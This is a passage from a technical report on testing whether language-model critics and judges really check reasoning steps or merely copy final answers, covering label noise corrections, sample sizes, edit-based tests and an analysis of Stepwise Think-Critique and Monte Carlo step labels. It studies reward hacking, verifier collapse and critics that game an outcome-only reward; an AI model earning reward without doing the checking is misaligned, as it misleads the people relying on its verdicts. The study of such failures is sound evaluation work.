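Judges may also apply a convention more generously than intended. In one case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a Gemini judge identified a student's error in simplifying a function but still awarded 11 of 14 marks by crediting later work on the wrong function. In another, it took a correct final area as evidence of the missing algebra and gave full credit.

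Even the first error can be hard to locate when a solution follows a bad plan. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 32.9% of the failed solutions it studied contained a false equation. One solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, but the multiplication and the calculations after it were correct. Judges need an explicit rule for labelling such steps, and evaluators should report them separately from false calculations.

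For the main test, an evaluator can keep each solution's steps up to and including the first error and drop the rest. Every faulty solution then contributes one wrong step, always the last one kept. A critic that is more likely to mark later steps wrong would score better because of this pattern, so the regression has to compare first errors with correct steps at similar positions in other solutions.

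### What label noise does

Random labelling mistakes make a critic look worse than it is, especially on right-answer solutions. Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones in both right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, a true gap of 50 points. The judge that supplies the held-out labels flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the critic's.

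| Per 1,000 steps | Right-answer solutions | Wrong-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong steps | 50 | 350 |
| Truly wrong steps that the judge labels wrong | 40 | 280 |
| Correct steps that the judge labels wrong | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| Critic's apparent detection rate | 33% | 55% |
| Critic's apparent false-alarm rate | 11% | 15% |
| Apparent gap | 22 points | 40 points |

In the right-answer group, more than half of the steps that the judge labels wrong are actually correct. The critic therefore seems to detect errors mainly when the answer is wrong, even though it works equally well in both groups. The apparent gap between how often the critic flags wrong steps and how often it flags correct ones equals the true gap multiplied by (A + B − 1), where A is the share of "wrong" labels that are accurate and B is the share of "correct" labels that are accurate. If the true gap is zero, this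 kind of label noise leaves the apparent gap at zero.

Errors that the judge and critic share can inflate the critic's measured accuracy. If both flag the same unusual but valid step, the test counts the critic's false alarm as a detection. Two related models could therefore appear to confirm each other's step checking.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Applied to wrong steps, it is:

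true share wrong = (share labelled wrong − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's detection rate − judge's false-alarm rate)

In the right-answer group, the judge labels 8.75% of steps as wrong, and the formula gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 5%, or 50 steps. To correct the critic's detection rate, the evaluator applies the formula again to only the 125 steps the critic flags. The judge labels 23% of these as wrong, so the corrected share is (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 24%, or 30 steps. The detection rate is therefore 30/50 = 60%, the correct value.

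The judge's error rates have to be estimated from a calibration set labelled by people, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it approves 30% of a very large test set, a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 calibration examples, split equally between correct and incorrect responses. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more correct or incorrect responses, depending on which contribute more uncertainty.

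The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same wherever the evaluator applies them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions. It measured judge quality as J, the rate of accepting correct answers plus the rate of rejecting wrong ones, minus 1. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Using one model's calibration for both gave a confident but reversed comparison of the two models.

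A judge's error rates could differ between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, or between steps the critic flags and steps it accepts. The evaluator should therefore calibrate the judge against human labels separately for each of the four combinations. This requires more labelling, but a single set of error rates could create or hide the difference that the test is meant to measure.

### How many wrong steps are enough?

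Wrong steps in right-answer solutions are usually the scarcest data. Suppose a critic flags 30 of 50 such steps, and the labels are accurate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%. This is enough to show that the critic's detection rate is above a 10% false-alarm rate, but not whether it catches most errors, because the interval includes 50%.

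Fifty wrong steps are too few to test a weak critic. If it flags 8 of the 50, the confidence interval for its detection rate is 8% to 29%, which includes a false-alarm rate of 10%. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true detection rate of 16% from that false-alarm rate would require about 220 wrong steps, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly. Estimating a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong steps, and to within 5 points roughly 385.

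If one step in 20 is wrong, as in the right-answer group above, finding 100 wrong steps requires labelling 2,000 steps, or 200 ten-step solutions. Yeadon and colleagues collected 24 faulty right-answer solutions, well short of this. If a critic caught half of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate would be 31% to 69%.

Harder problems produce more of these errors, as the ProcessBench counts showed. Sampling more hard problems does not by itself distort the detection and false-alarm rates for those problems, but the rates may differ on easy ones.

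These calculations treat the wrong steps as independent. If several solutions to one problem contain the same mistake, the critic may catch all of them or none, which would make the true uncertainty larger than calculated. A bootstrap that resamples whole problems, with all their solutions and steps, accounts for this.

### Changing the solution to test causes

To find out why a critic gave a mark, the evaluator has to change one part of a solution and compare the marks before and after. The critics from the equation example should respond differently:

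| Change | Step checker | Outcome copier | Prospects critic | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error in one step but keep the right answer | Flags that step | No change | Flags it only if such errors usually lead to failure | No change |
| Replace the right answer with a wrong one but keep the steps | Flags only the final line | Flags every step | Flags only the final line | No change |
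| Hide the final answer | No change to the step marks | Marks follow its guess about the answer | No change to the step marks | No change |
| Cut the solution short after step t | No change up to step t | Marks follow its forecast of the answer | No change up to step t | No change |

An evaluator could insert an error in the equation example by taking a solution that correctly rejects −2 and answers 3, then changing the reason for rejecting −2 to a false one, that the square root of a negative number is not real. Only the mark on that step should change. In the second test, the evaluator would leave the sound steps alone and change the final line from 3 to 1. A model that copies its verdict on the final answer onto the steps would change their marks only if it recognised that 1 was wrong.

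These predictions for the prospects critic assume that each mark depends only on the text up to that step. Two more edits are needed to distinguish it from the step checker. One is a false remark that does not affect the answer, and only the step checker should flag it. The other is a valid step that leads towards a dead end, and only the prospects critic should flag it.

Taşaltı and colleagues ran a version of the first two tests on CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a right answer only if a language-model judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 right-answer solutions by two Qwen3.5 models and made four edited copies of each. The first changed a number between 40% and 70% of the way through, usually by a digit or two, but never one from the question or answer. The second replaced only the final answer. The third replaced the answer everywhere it appeared, so the reasoning supported the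 wrong result. The fourth deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer.

| Share of solutions accepted | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer replaced | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Judges should reject a wrong final answer, so the third row alone is not evidence of copying. In the fourth row, the reasoning contains more false statements, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accept it more often than when only the final line is wrong. Their verdicts seem to depend heavily on whether the reasoning agrees with the stated answer. R1-distill, the metric's intended judge, does not show this pattern and accepts most wrong answers in both cases.

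The judges' lack of response to the mid-solution edit is harder to interpret. They may have missed the changed number, or noticed it and treated it as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. The judges also gave only one verdict per solution. Marks for every step would show whether the edit made them doubt that step in particular.

How often judges catch an error depends heavily on its type. *C2-Faith* (2026) had a language model rewrite one middle step of a correct solution so that it no longer followed logically, and all three of its judges caught 79.8% of these changes. Both experiments kept errors away from the beginning and end of the solution so that a judge could not find them by position. A plainly illogical step in a short solution is much easier to catch than a single changed digit in a long one, so a test needs several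 kinds of error.

### Controls for inserted errors

Unedited solutions are needed as controls because a critic that flags everything would catch every inserted error. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), a Qwen judge caught 87.1% of the inserted faults but also rejected 53.3% of the sound optimization models.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed design based on mutation testing, in which software engineers insert known faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Hu and colleagues applied this method to judges that review language models' explanations of security flaws in code. They had a model write its reasoning as a structured record, then used 13 kinds of edit to introduce eight types of error, such as omitting a step or reversing the verdict.

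A judge received credit only if it reported the type of error that the edit had introduced. Reporting a different type counted as a false alarm. The scoring excluded errors already present in the original record.

Judges differed widely under these rules. For reasoning that relied on code that can never run, GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 35% of the inserted errors, depending on the class of security flaw, and raised no false alarms. Mistral Large caught all of them but raised false alarms on 15% to 22% of the other edited records. The equivalent test for step critiques would require a flag on the edited step and count new flags on earlier steps as false alarms.

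Hu and colleagues also split natural reasoning errors by whether the final verdict was right. Their automated auditor reported errors at nearly the same rates in both groups. For incorrect changes of program state, for example, the rate was 39% in each. If wrong steps are equally common in both groups, a critic gains nothing by copying the outcome, and a pooled comparison is much less misleading. Yes-or-no tasks, where a model can often guess correctly, are therefore useful for testing step critiques. However, the auditor misses some types of error, so the true rates may differ more between the groups than reported.

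For self-critique, the edited text has to pass as the model's own. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used a language model to write a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the preceding ones. It also created paraphrases that kept the original meaning. These paraphrases are a useful control because a critic that flags them as often as errors may only be reacting to unfamiliar wording.

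A test that deletes steps shows little unless the instructions require every step to be present. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which a required calculation had been removed. But they had been asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing calculation from the rest. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), detection of omissions rose from 31% with a generic prompt to 79% with one that listed types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%.

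### Hiding or revealing the answer

An evaluator can also leave the solution unchanged and vary only what the critic is told about the final answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested judges comparing summaries under five conditions: no label for the source of each summary, the true label, a reversed label, an official-looking but uninformative badge, and a reversed label followed by the true one. For step critiques, the label could state that the final answer is right or wrong. A critic that checks the steps should give the same marks in all five conditions. The badge condition shows whether adding a note changes the marks regardless of what the note says.

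Yeadon and colleagues ask a critic for a first assessment, then reveal the correct answer and ask it to revise. Because a second attempt alone could change the assessment, they also run a control condition in which they ask for the same revision without revealing the answer. The difference between the two conditions isolates the effect of the answer.

Chang and Geng compare audited revisions with a single first attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2% after the misleading hint, then rose to 96.6% after the audit. The 0.4-point gain over the original accuracy is well within the margin of error, though they interpret it as exceeding the model's original ability.

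Tests on inserted errors cannot replace tests on natural ones. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) inserted faults into software design diagrams and found that a judge could do well on inserted faults but poorly against human annotation, or the reverse. Human annotation was still needed to assess false alarms and ambiguous judgements. For self-labels, an evaluator needs the within-outcome test to measure how the critic handles the errors a model makes on its own, and the edits to find out what changes the critic's marks.

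## What happens when a model is rewarded for a critique that matches the final answer?

Step labels cost much more than checks of the final answer, so a developer may reward a self-critique only for its verdict on the answer and hope that its marks on earlier steps improve too. Xu and colleagues took this approach in Stepwise Think-Critique (December 2025, since revised). They report enough raw counts to show what changed in the step marks.

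### How Stepwise Think-Critique trains its critic

After each reasoning step, which ends at a blank line, the model writes a short justification and a score of 1 or 0. The last step gives the final answer, so the last score, s_T, is the model's verdict on its own answer.

The starting model is a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. It first learns to imitate critiques by GPT-5. Xu and colleagues sampled 10,000 solutions from the starting model and had GPT-5 critique the steps. They discarded every solution where GPT-5's score for the final answer disagreed with the answer key. This filter, along with checks on length and format, left 5,056 solutions.

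The filter checks only GPT-5's last score in each solution. It may also remove some of the most useful examples, because it drops solutions where GPT-5 found a wrong step and therefore rejected a final answer that was right.

The second phase is reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each solution's reward with the group average. The critique reward is

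R = 1 if s_T = o, and 0 otherwise

Besides the critique reward, training uses one reward for right answers and another for well-formed critiques. The critique reward changes only the critique text, while the other two also change the reasoning text. Training left out the critique reward for about the first 450 updates, then switched every 40 updates between rewarding right answers and rewarding critiques so that the two goals would interfere less.

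GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Xu and colleagues use groups of eight, but four solutions to √(x + 6) = x are enough to illustrate this. Solutions A and B reach the right answer, 3, but B rejects −2 in step 3 for a false reason, that the square root of a negative number is not real. C and D accept −2 in step 3 and answer 1.

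| Solution | Held-out labels, steps 1–3 | Self-labels, steps 1–3 | Outcome | Self-label on the answer | Critique reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a solution with reward 1 gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 ≈ 0.58, and one with reward 0 gets −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73. Every critique token (a word or part of a word) in a solution gets the same advantage. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls this the central limitation of training reasoning on a single score for the whole sequence.

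In this group, training reinforces B's failure to notice the false reason and C's flags on two correct steps. D is the only solution that finds the error without flagging correct steps, but training makes its critiques of all three steps less likely because it then approved the wrong answer.

### When do the earlier labels affect the reward?

A single group can mislead, and training averages over many thousands. Consider the moment when the model is about to mark step t, and let p be the probability that it flags the step. Let Q₀ be the chance that the last label will match the outcome if it flags the step, and Q₁ the chance if it accepts the step. Before GRPO's rescaling, the average push is

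push towards flagging = p(1 − p)(Q₀ − Q₁)

If the last label does not depend on the mark for step t, valid and invalid marks earn the same reward on average, so Q₀ equals Q₁ and the average push is zero. Only chance or some other part of training can then change how the model marks that step. By this indifference argument, a reward for the last label does not train the intermediate labels unless the last label depends on them.

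Dependence alone does not make the intermediate labels valid either. Suppose a flag on step t makes a final 0 more likely by some amount d, whatever the outcome turns out to be, and has no effect on the answer. The flag then raises the chance of a match by d when the answer is wrong and lowers it by d when the answer is right. With V_t as the continuation value, the chance that the solution will end correctly,

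Q₀ − Q₁ = d(1 − 2V_t)

Training therefore makes a flag more likely when V_t is below 50% and less likely when V_t is above 50%, which produces the prospects critic. In the earlier example, both steps are correct, but V_t was 70% after step 1 and 40% after step 2. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the push towards flagging is −0.06 at step 1 and +0.03 at step 2. Training would also push the model to accept an error that it usually repaired later.

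The result is better if the model bases its last label on what its critiques found. It could check each step, note which errors affect the answer, and use those notes to choose the label. Training would favour this method if it predicted the outcome better than a general impression did. The result therefore depends largely on whether checking steps is the easiest way for a particular model to improve its last label.

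The model reads each inline critique before it writes the next step, so a critique can lead it into an obvious mistake. During a critique-only update, such a critique can earn full reward if the last score is 0. Updates that reward right answers work against this because they also change the critique text.

Developers of other kinds of verifier have also found that a reward for the final answer alone doesn't measure how the verifier reached it. *VeriCUA* (2026), which studies judges of software agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that such a reward gives a verdict the same score whether or not the judge first checked the interface. It therefore adds a term for whether the judge checked. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a source supports a claim. A correct label with poor reasoning earns 1 under its all-or-nothing reward, but 0.28 when the reward also scores the reasoning.

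*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) advises against training a process objective on outcomes alone. The paper uses access-control rules so that a program can check the reasons exactly. An outcome-only signal is "blind to reasons" and disappears once the verdicts are nearly always right. In GRPO, the signal disappears when every solution in the group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

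Xu and colleagues reply that rewarding a model for the right final verdict should also improve its intermediate critiques, because the reward penalises false judgements that lead to a wrong verdict. They compare this to models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose intermediate reasoning improves when they are rewarded for right answers, even though nobody labels that reasoning.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. A model usually needs its working to reach a hard answer, so a reward for the answer favours working that helps. But it can reach a verdict by rereading the solution and ignoring its own earlier marks. The model is also rewarded for false judgements that come before a right verdict, as in solutions B and C. The reply could still be correct in practice, and other verifiers trained on verdicts alone provide some evidence that it is.

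### Do step judgements improve in other verifiers?

*RL Tango* (2025) trains two models together, a generator that solves problems and a verifier that judges every step of each finished solution and then gives a final verdict. The verifier's reward depends on the verdict and the format, and its mathematics training uses no step labels. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter verifier has an average first-error F1 of 43.9%, with 53.1% on GSM8K, 48.2% on MATH, 37.8% on OlympiadBench and 36.3% on Omni-MATH.

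These scores are well above the roughly 31%, 27% and 26% that a verifier would get on GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH by copying the answer and guessing the error's position, so the verifier does locate some errors. It is less clear how much of this ability came from the reward, because the results don't include a ProcessBench score for the verifier before training. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averages 32.6% when prompted, but the verifier started from the version without instruction training.

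*RL Tango* also tracks step judgements during training on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can generate the correct result of every step. After a short supervised phase to teach the verifier the format, reinforcement learning rewarded only its verdict. Its step F1 on unseen lists still rose together with its verdict F1.

This supports Xu and colleagues' reply, but in a setting that favours it. One wrong letter normally makes the final string wrong, so checking the letters is a good way to judge the answer. A wrong step hardly ever leaves the final answer correct, which is the case where rewarding the verdict and rewarding the steps would give different results.

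During joint training, the generator was usually wrong at first, so the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time, which also ruined its step judgements. Giving more weight to the rarer solutions with right answers fixed this. Similar problems might be harder to spot. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stops improving.

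Rewarding a verifier for its verdict can leave mistaken objections uncorrected, as one printed verification shows. The solution analyses the sign of log n × (2 − log n) / (log n − 3) and wrongly answers 1000. The verifier accepts the first ten steps, flags the last seven and correctly rejects the answer. Step 12 is false because it calls the fraction positive when log n is between 0 and 1, where it is negative. But the verifier objects that an integer n cannot be less than 1, which confuses n with log n. Its objections to steps 14 and 15 are correct. The correct and mistaken objections all received the same reward.

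Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *StepWiser* that this kind of training assumes a model must implicitly learn to judge the steps in order to judge the answer well. They instead reward their own judge for each step separately. To label a step, they let a model finish the solution 16 times from before the step and 16 times from after it, then compare the success rates. These labels still come from final answers. Their best 7-billion-parameter judge averages 61.9% on ProcessBench, compared with 43.9% for *RL Tango*.

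Xiong and colleagues attribute the 18-point gap to the richer signal, but the two systems have other differences, including starting model, training data and step length. They also trained a plain classifier on the same step labels, without written reasoning or reinforcement learning. It averaged only 39.7%, below *RL Tango*, so step labels do not guarantee a better judge.

The two averages may not be on the same scale. ProcessBench's own F1 combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on error-free ones. Xiong and colleagues say they divided the solutions by whether the final answer is right, and their percentages are consistent with groups of 200 and 500, the sizes this division produces. Under that division, a solution with a wrong step but a right final answer belongs to the group they call "correct".

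This division allows a rough comparison by outcome. ProcessBench's counts imply that a judge that accepts every step would score 96.5%, 81.2%, 67.8% and 48.2% on the right-answer solutions in the four subsets. The best StepWiser judge scores 74.5%, 67.4%, 48.8% and 50.6%, so it does better than accepting every step only on the last subset, Omni-MATH. Each score combines errors found with sound solutions accepted, so the within-outcome test would still need separate detection and false-alarm rates.

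StepWiser also shows that a judge can become less likely to flag errors when most of its training labels are positive. Xiong and colleagues normally train on equal numbers of positive and negative labels. When they skipped only this balancing for a 7-billion-parameter judge, most of its training labels were positive. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 41.6% on wrong-answer solutions and rose from 72.6% to 80.2% on right-answer solutions.

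Another option is to reward a critique for its usefulness. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) have a model solve a problem, critique its solution and then write several corrections. They argue that rewarding only the final result invites reward hacking, because a model can write a correct critique and still answer wrongly, or write a bad critique and still answer correctly. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. They instead reward a critique by the share of corrections that succeed, and subtract a penalty when hand-written rules detect an invented claim.

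Removing the critique reward lowered average answer accuracy from 68.8% to 64.2% for one model and from 78.4% to 73.2% for another. These drops show that the reward helps the model correct its answers, but not that the critiques are valid, because a critique that blames a correct step can still prompt a successful second attempt. *DeepSeekMath-V2* adds a reward that directly targets valid criticisms.

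### More errors caught, and more false alarms

Xu and colleagues tested their critic on 240 of its own solutions from each of five mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels. They compared it with an earlier version trained to imitate GPT-5's critiques, and with a version that then had reinforcement learning without the critique reward. The last column is this report's own calculation.

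| Training | Detection rate | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 critiques only | 31.1% | 94.3% | 45.9% | 1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% | 46.4% | 1.07 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% | 67.4% | 1.22 |

The critique reward changed the step marks, even though it scored only the last one. Detection was almost 26 points higher and acceptance almost 9 points lower than in the model trained without it. For this model, the results therefore contradict a strict form of the indifference argument, in which the reward has no effect on intermediate labels. The critic could have become better at telling wrong steps from correct ones, or just more willing to flag steps.

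Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. Suppose every step gives the critic some amount of evidence of an error, and the critic flags the step when the evidence passes a cut-off. Wrong steps give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their averages in units of their spread:

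d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the critic cannot tell wrong steps from correct ones. Lowering the cut-off raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ the same.

With the critique reward, sensitivity (d′) rises from −0.48 − (−1.55) ≈ 1.07 to 0.18 − (−1.04) ≈ 1.22. It rises on all five benchmarks, by 0.12 to 0.26, which is some sign of better discrimination. The model already had most of this sensitivity after imitating GPT-5.

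The effect on F1 can be split in the same way. The average rates in the table give an F1 of 47.3% without the critique reward and 68.5% with it (Xu and colleagues' figures differ slightly because they average the F1 of each benchmark). If d′ had stayed at 1.07 and the cut-off had moved just enough to raise false alarms to the trained critic's 14.9%, detection would have been 51% and F1 about 64%. So roughly 16 of the 21 points come from greater readiness to flag. A critic with a d′ of 1.07 and an ideal cut-off would reach an F1 of 70%, slightly more than the trained critic.

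These figures assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for wrong and correct steps. Two pairs of rates are too few to test this. If the spread for wrong steps were about three-quarters of the spread for correct ones, both critics would lie on a single curve, and a lower cut-off would explain the whole change. If the spread for wrong steps were larger than for correct ones, d′ would understate the real improvement. The calculation also treats GPT-5-mini's labels as correct and ignores differences between the solutions, although each model wrote its own.

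Flag precision needs fewer assumptions. Adding the published counts over the five benchmarks gives:

| | Without the critique reward | With the critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged | 22,907 | 53,671 |
| Of these, truly wrong | 13,016 | 26,389 |
| Of these, truly correct | 9,891 | 27,282 |
| Flag precision | 56.8% | 49.2% |

The trained critic catches twice as many wrong steps, but also raises almost three times as many false alarms. Precision falls on every benchmark. Errors becoming rarer doesn't explain the drop, since about 20% of all steps are wrong in both columns. The extra false alarms may be acceptable to a reader who wants to miss fewer errors, but someone who investigates each flag will now find nothing wrong slightly more than half the time.

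### How much depends on the judge

GPT-5-mini's step labels are not backed by human labels. Xu and colleagues report that the model matches the answer key on about 90% of final answers, but this does not test its labels for intermediate steps. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the roughly 60,000 steps from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

GPT-5-mini marks 19.2% of these steps wrong, and Claude marks only 10.1%. The critic's F1 barely changes with the judge, from 71.0% to 71.4%, but its flag precision depends on how common errors are. The 48% given earlier for AIME24 relied on GPT-5-mini's labels. With Claude's labels, detection is 64.4% and acceptance 80.1%, so precision is

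0.101 × 0.644 / (0.101 × 0.644 + 0.899 × 0.199) ≈ 27%

By Claude's standard, nearly three of every four of GPT-5-mini's flags are false alarms, and GPT-5-mini misses 13.6% of the errors that Claude finds. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini flags too much, but the 13.6% miss rate contradicts their claim that it almost never misses an error Claude finds. Claude may also be too lenient, and only people could settle which judge is more accurate.

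The most informative steps are those that GPT-5-mini calls wrong but Claude accepts, which make up about 10.5% of all steps. The critic treats these disputed steps almost like the errors on which both judges agree. Combining the published rates shows that it flagged between 50% and 63% of the disputed steps and between 59% and 75% of the agreed errors, but only about 15% of the steps that both judges accept.

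Some of the disputed steps may contain real errors that Claude missed. But the critic learned to write critiques from GPT-5, which is closely related to GPT-5-mini, so the critic and GPT-5-mini may wrongly flag some of the same steps. Scoring the critic with GPT-5-mini's labels would then count those false alarms as detections.

The same concern applies to the comparison with seven external step scorers, which were all run on the critic's own solutions. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averages an F1 of 65.9%, against 67.4% for the critic. Xu and colleagues gave each scorer the cut-off that maximised its F1 on each benchmark. The critic's 1.5-point lead is small enough that a shared tendency to flag the same kinds of error could explain it. Still, the critic is a small model, and matching specialised scorers without a tuned cut-off is a respectable result.

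### The case against reward hacking

Xu and colleagues say they found no evidence of reward hacking. They point out that the critic's verdicts vary. It rejects 21% of its final answers, while 29% are wrong, and it flags 23% of steps, close to the 19% that GPT-5-mini labels wrong. They also include examples of useful critiques.

The rates rule out little beyond the kind of collapse that *RL Tango* reported. A critic that flagged 19% of steps at random would match GPT-5-mini's rate. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, 57% of the final answers are wrong, but the critic rejects 18%. On OlympiadBench, it flags 35.5% of steps when 25.2% are wrong.

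The examples are better evidence, because several come from solutions that reach the right answer, where a critic that copied the outcome would not flag an error. In one, the problem asks how many battalions of exactly 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers an army can form. In step 3, the model writes that the force must meet or exceed those numbers. The critic flags the misreading at once, even though the solution goes on to reach the right answer, 225.

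In the lottery problem, the critic flags an invalid shortcut, but the step already includes the words "Wait, no". The critic also flags a wrong formula in a problem about prime numbers after the same words. It could be responding to the model's expressed doubt without checking the formula. Deleting such phrases and collecting the critic's marks again would test this. In another printed case, the critic accepts the claim that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, rather than 3 million.

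The critic catches 57.3% of wrong steps but only 42.6% of wrong answers, which is further evidence against simple copying because its step marks cannot all repeat its final verdict. The gap was already there after the model had imitated GPT-5, when it caught 31.1% of wrong steps and 11.4% of wrong answers. Unfinished solutions may also explain part of the gap, since their steps count toward the first figure but they have no final score to count toward the second. A critic that judges a solution's prospects could produce the same pattern by flagging steps when success looked unlikely and then approving the answer after the solution appeared to recover.

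The critiques have little effect on the solutions. The trained model answers 48.5% of problems correctly on the first attempt with critiques switched off and 48.4% with them on. The starting model scored 41.2%, but nothing in these results links the improvement to the critiques, so better answers are not evidence that the critiques work. The similar accuracy with and without critiques is also little evidence about whether they are valid, because the model could be ignoring valid critiques.

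Xu and colleagues also used the step marks to reward the reasoning. First-attempt accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They do not consider this a robust gain. Half of the steps flagged as errors were correct, so a reward based on the flags would often penalize sound reasoning. The way they converted marks into rewards may also have contributed to the weak result.

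None of the published tables separates right-answer from wrong-answer solutions. Xu and colleagues already have the outcome, the self-labels and GPT-5-mini's labels for every completed solution, so they could run a first version of the within-outcome test without generating new data. They could start with the 240 AIME24 solutions, which also have Claude's labels. If the critique reward mainly added flags to wrong-answer solutions, on both correct and wrong steps, the model learned to predict failure. If detection rose more than false alarms among right-answer solutions, at similar continuation values, the reward improved the model's step checking.

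## Do step scorers trained from final answers end up judging the answer?

Stepwise Think-Critique rewards only the last mark in a solution. A more common approach gives every step a training label but still computes the labels from final answers. Developers use these labels to train step scorers, which are process reward models that give each step of a solution a number, mostly without a reason. Step scorers usually grade other models' work, so they provide evidence about the effects of training on such labels, but not about how a model judges its own steps.

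### How Monte Carlo labelling works

To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution several times from that step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. If k of N continuations succeed, the step can get either of two labels:

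soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Suppose the completer continues eight times from the false claim in the equation example, that both 3 and −2 satisfy √(x + 6) = x, and in three of those continuations it retests −2, drops it and answers 3. The soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, so the hard rule labels a false statement as a correct step in the training data. The opposite mistake occurs on difficult problems. If the completer cannot finish the problem even from a valid step, all eight continuations fail and the valid step gets a 0.

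Sampling more continuations doesn't help, because the labels estimate the wrong quantity. As N grows, the soft label approaches the continuation value V_t, the chance of eventual success. The hard label becomes more lenient:

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − V_t)^N

A wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing when N is 8 and a 97% chance when N is 32.

At the final step nothing is left to continue, so the label is the outcome, o. Yang and colleagues describe the Monte Carlo estimate as "anchored to the final target", and at this step it equals that target. With hard labels, an early step passes if any continuation reaches the correct answer, but the last step passes only if this particular solution did.

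Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that hard labels from seven completers agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, ran completers on ProcessBench's human-labelled solutions to see where such disagreements occur. When a completer rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first error too early. On problems it usually solved, a stronger Qwen completer tended to place the error too late, because it could still recover after the real mistake. We'd expect both patterns if the labels measure a completer's chance of reaching the right answer from each step.

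### Why a scorer can pick good answers without finding errors

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tested what scorers learn from these labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on different labels and gave each scorer two tests. In ProcessBench, the scorer has to find the first wrong step in a solution. In best-of-eight, it picks one of eight solutions to the same problem, and the result is how often its pick has the right answer.

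| Source of training labels | Training samples | Average first-error F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

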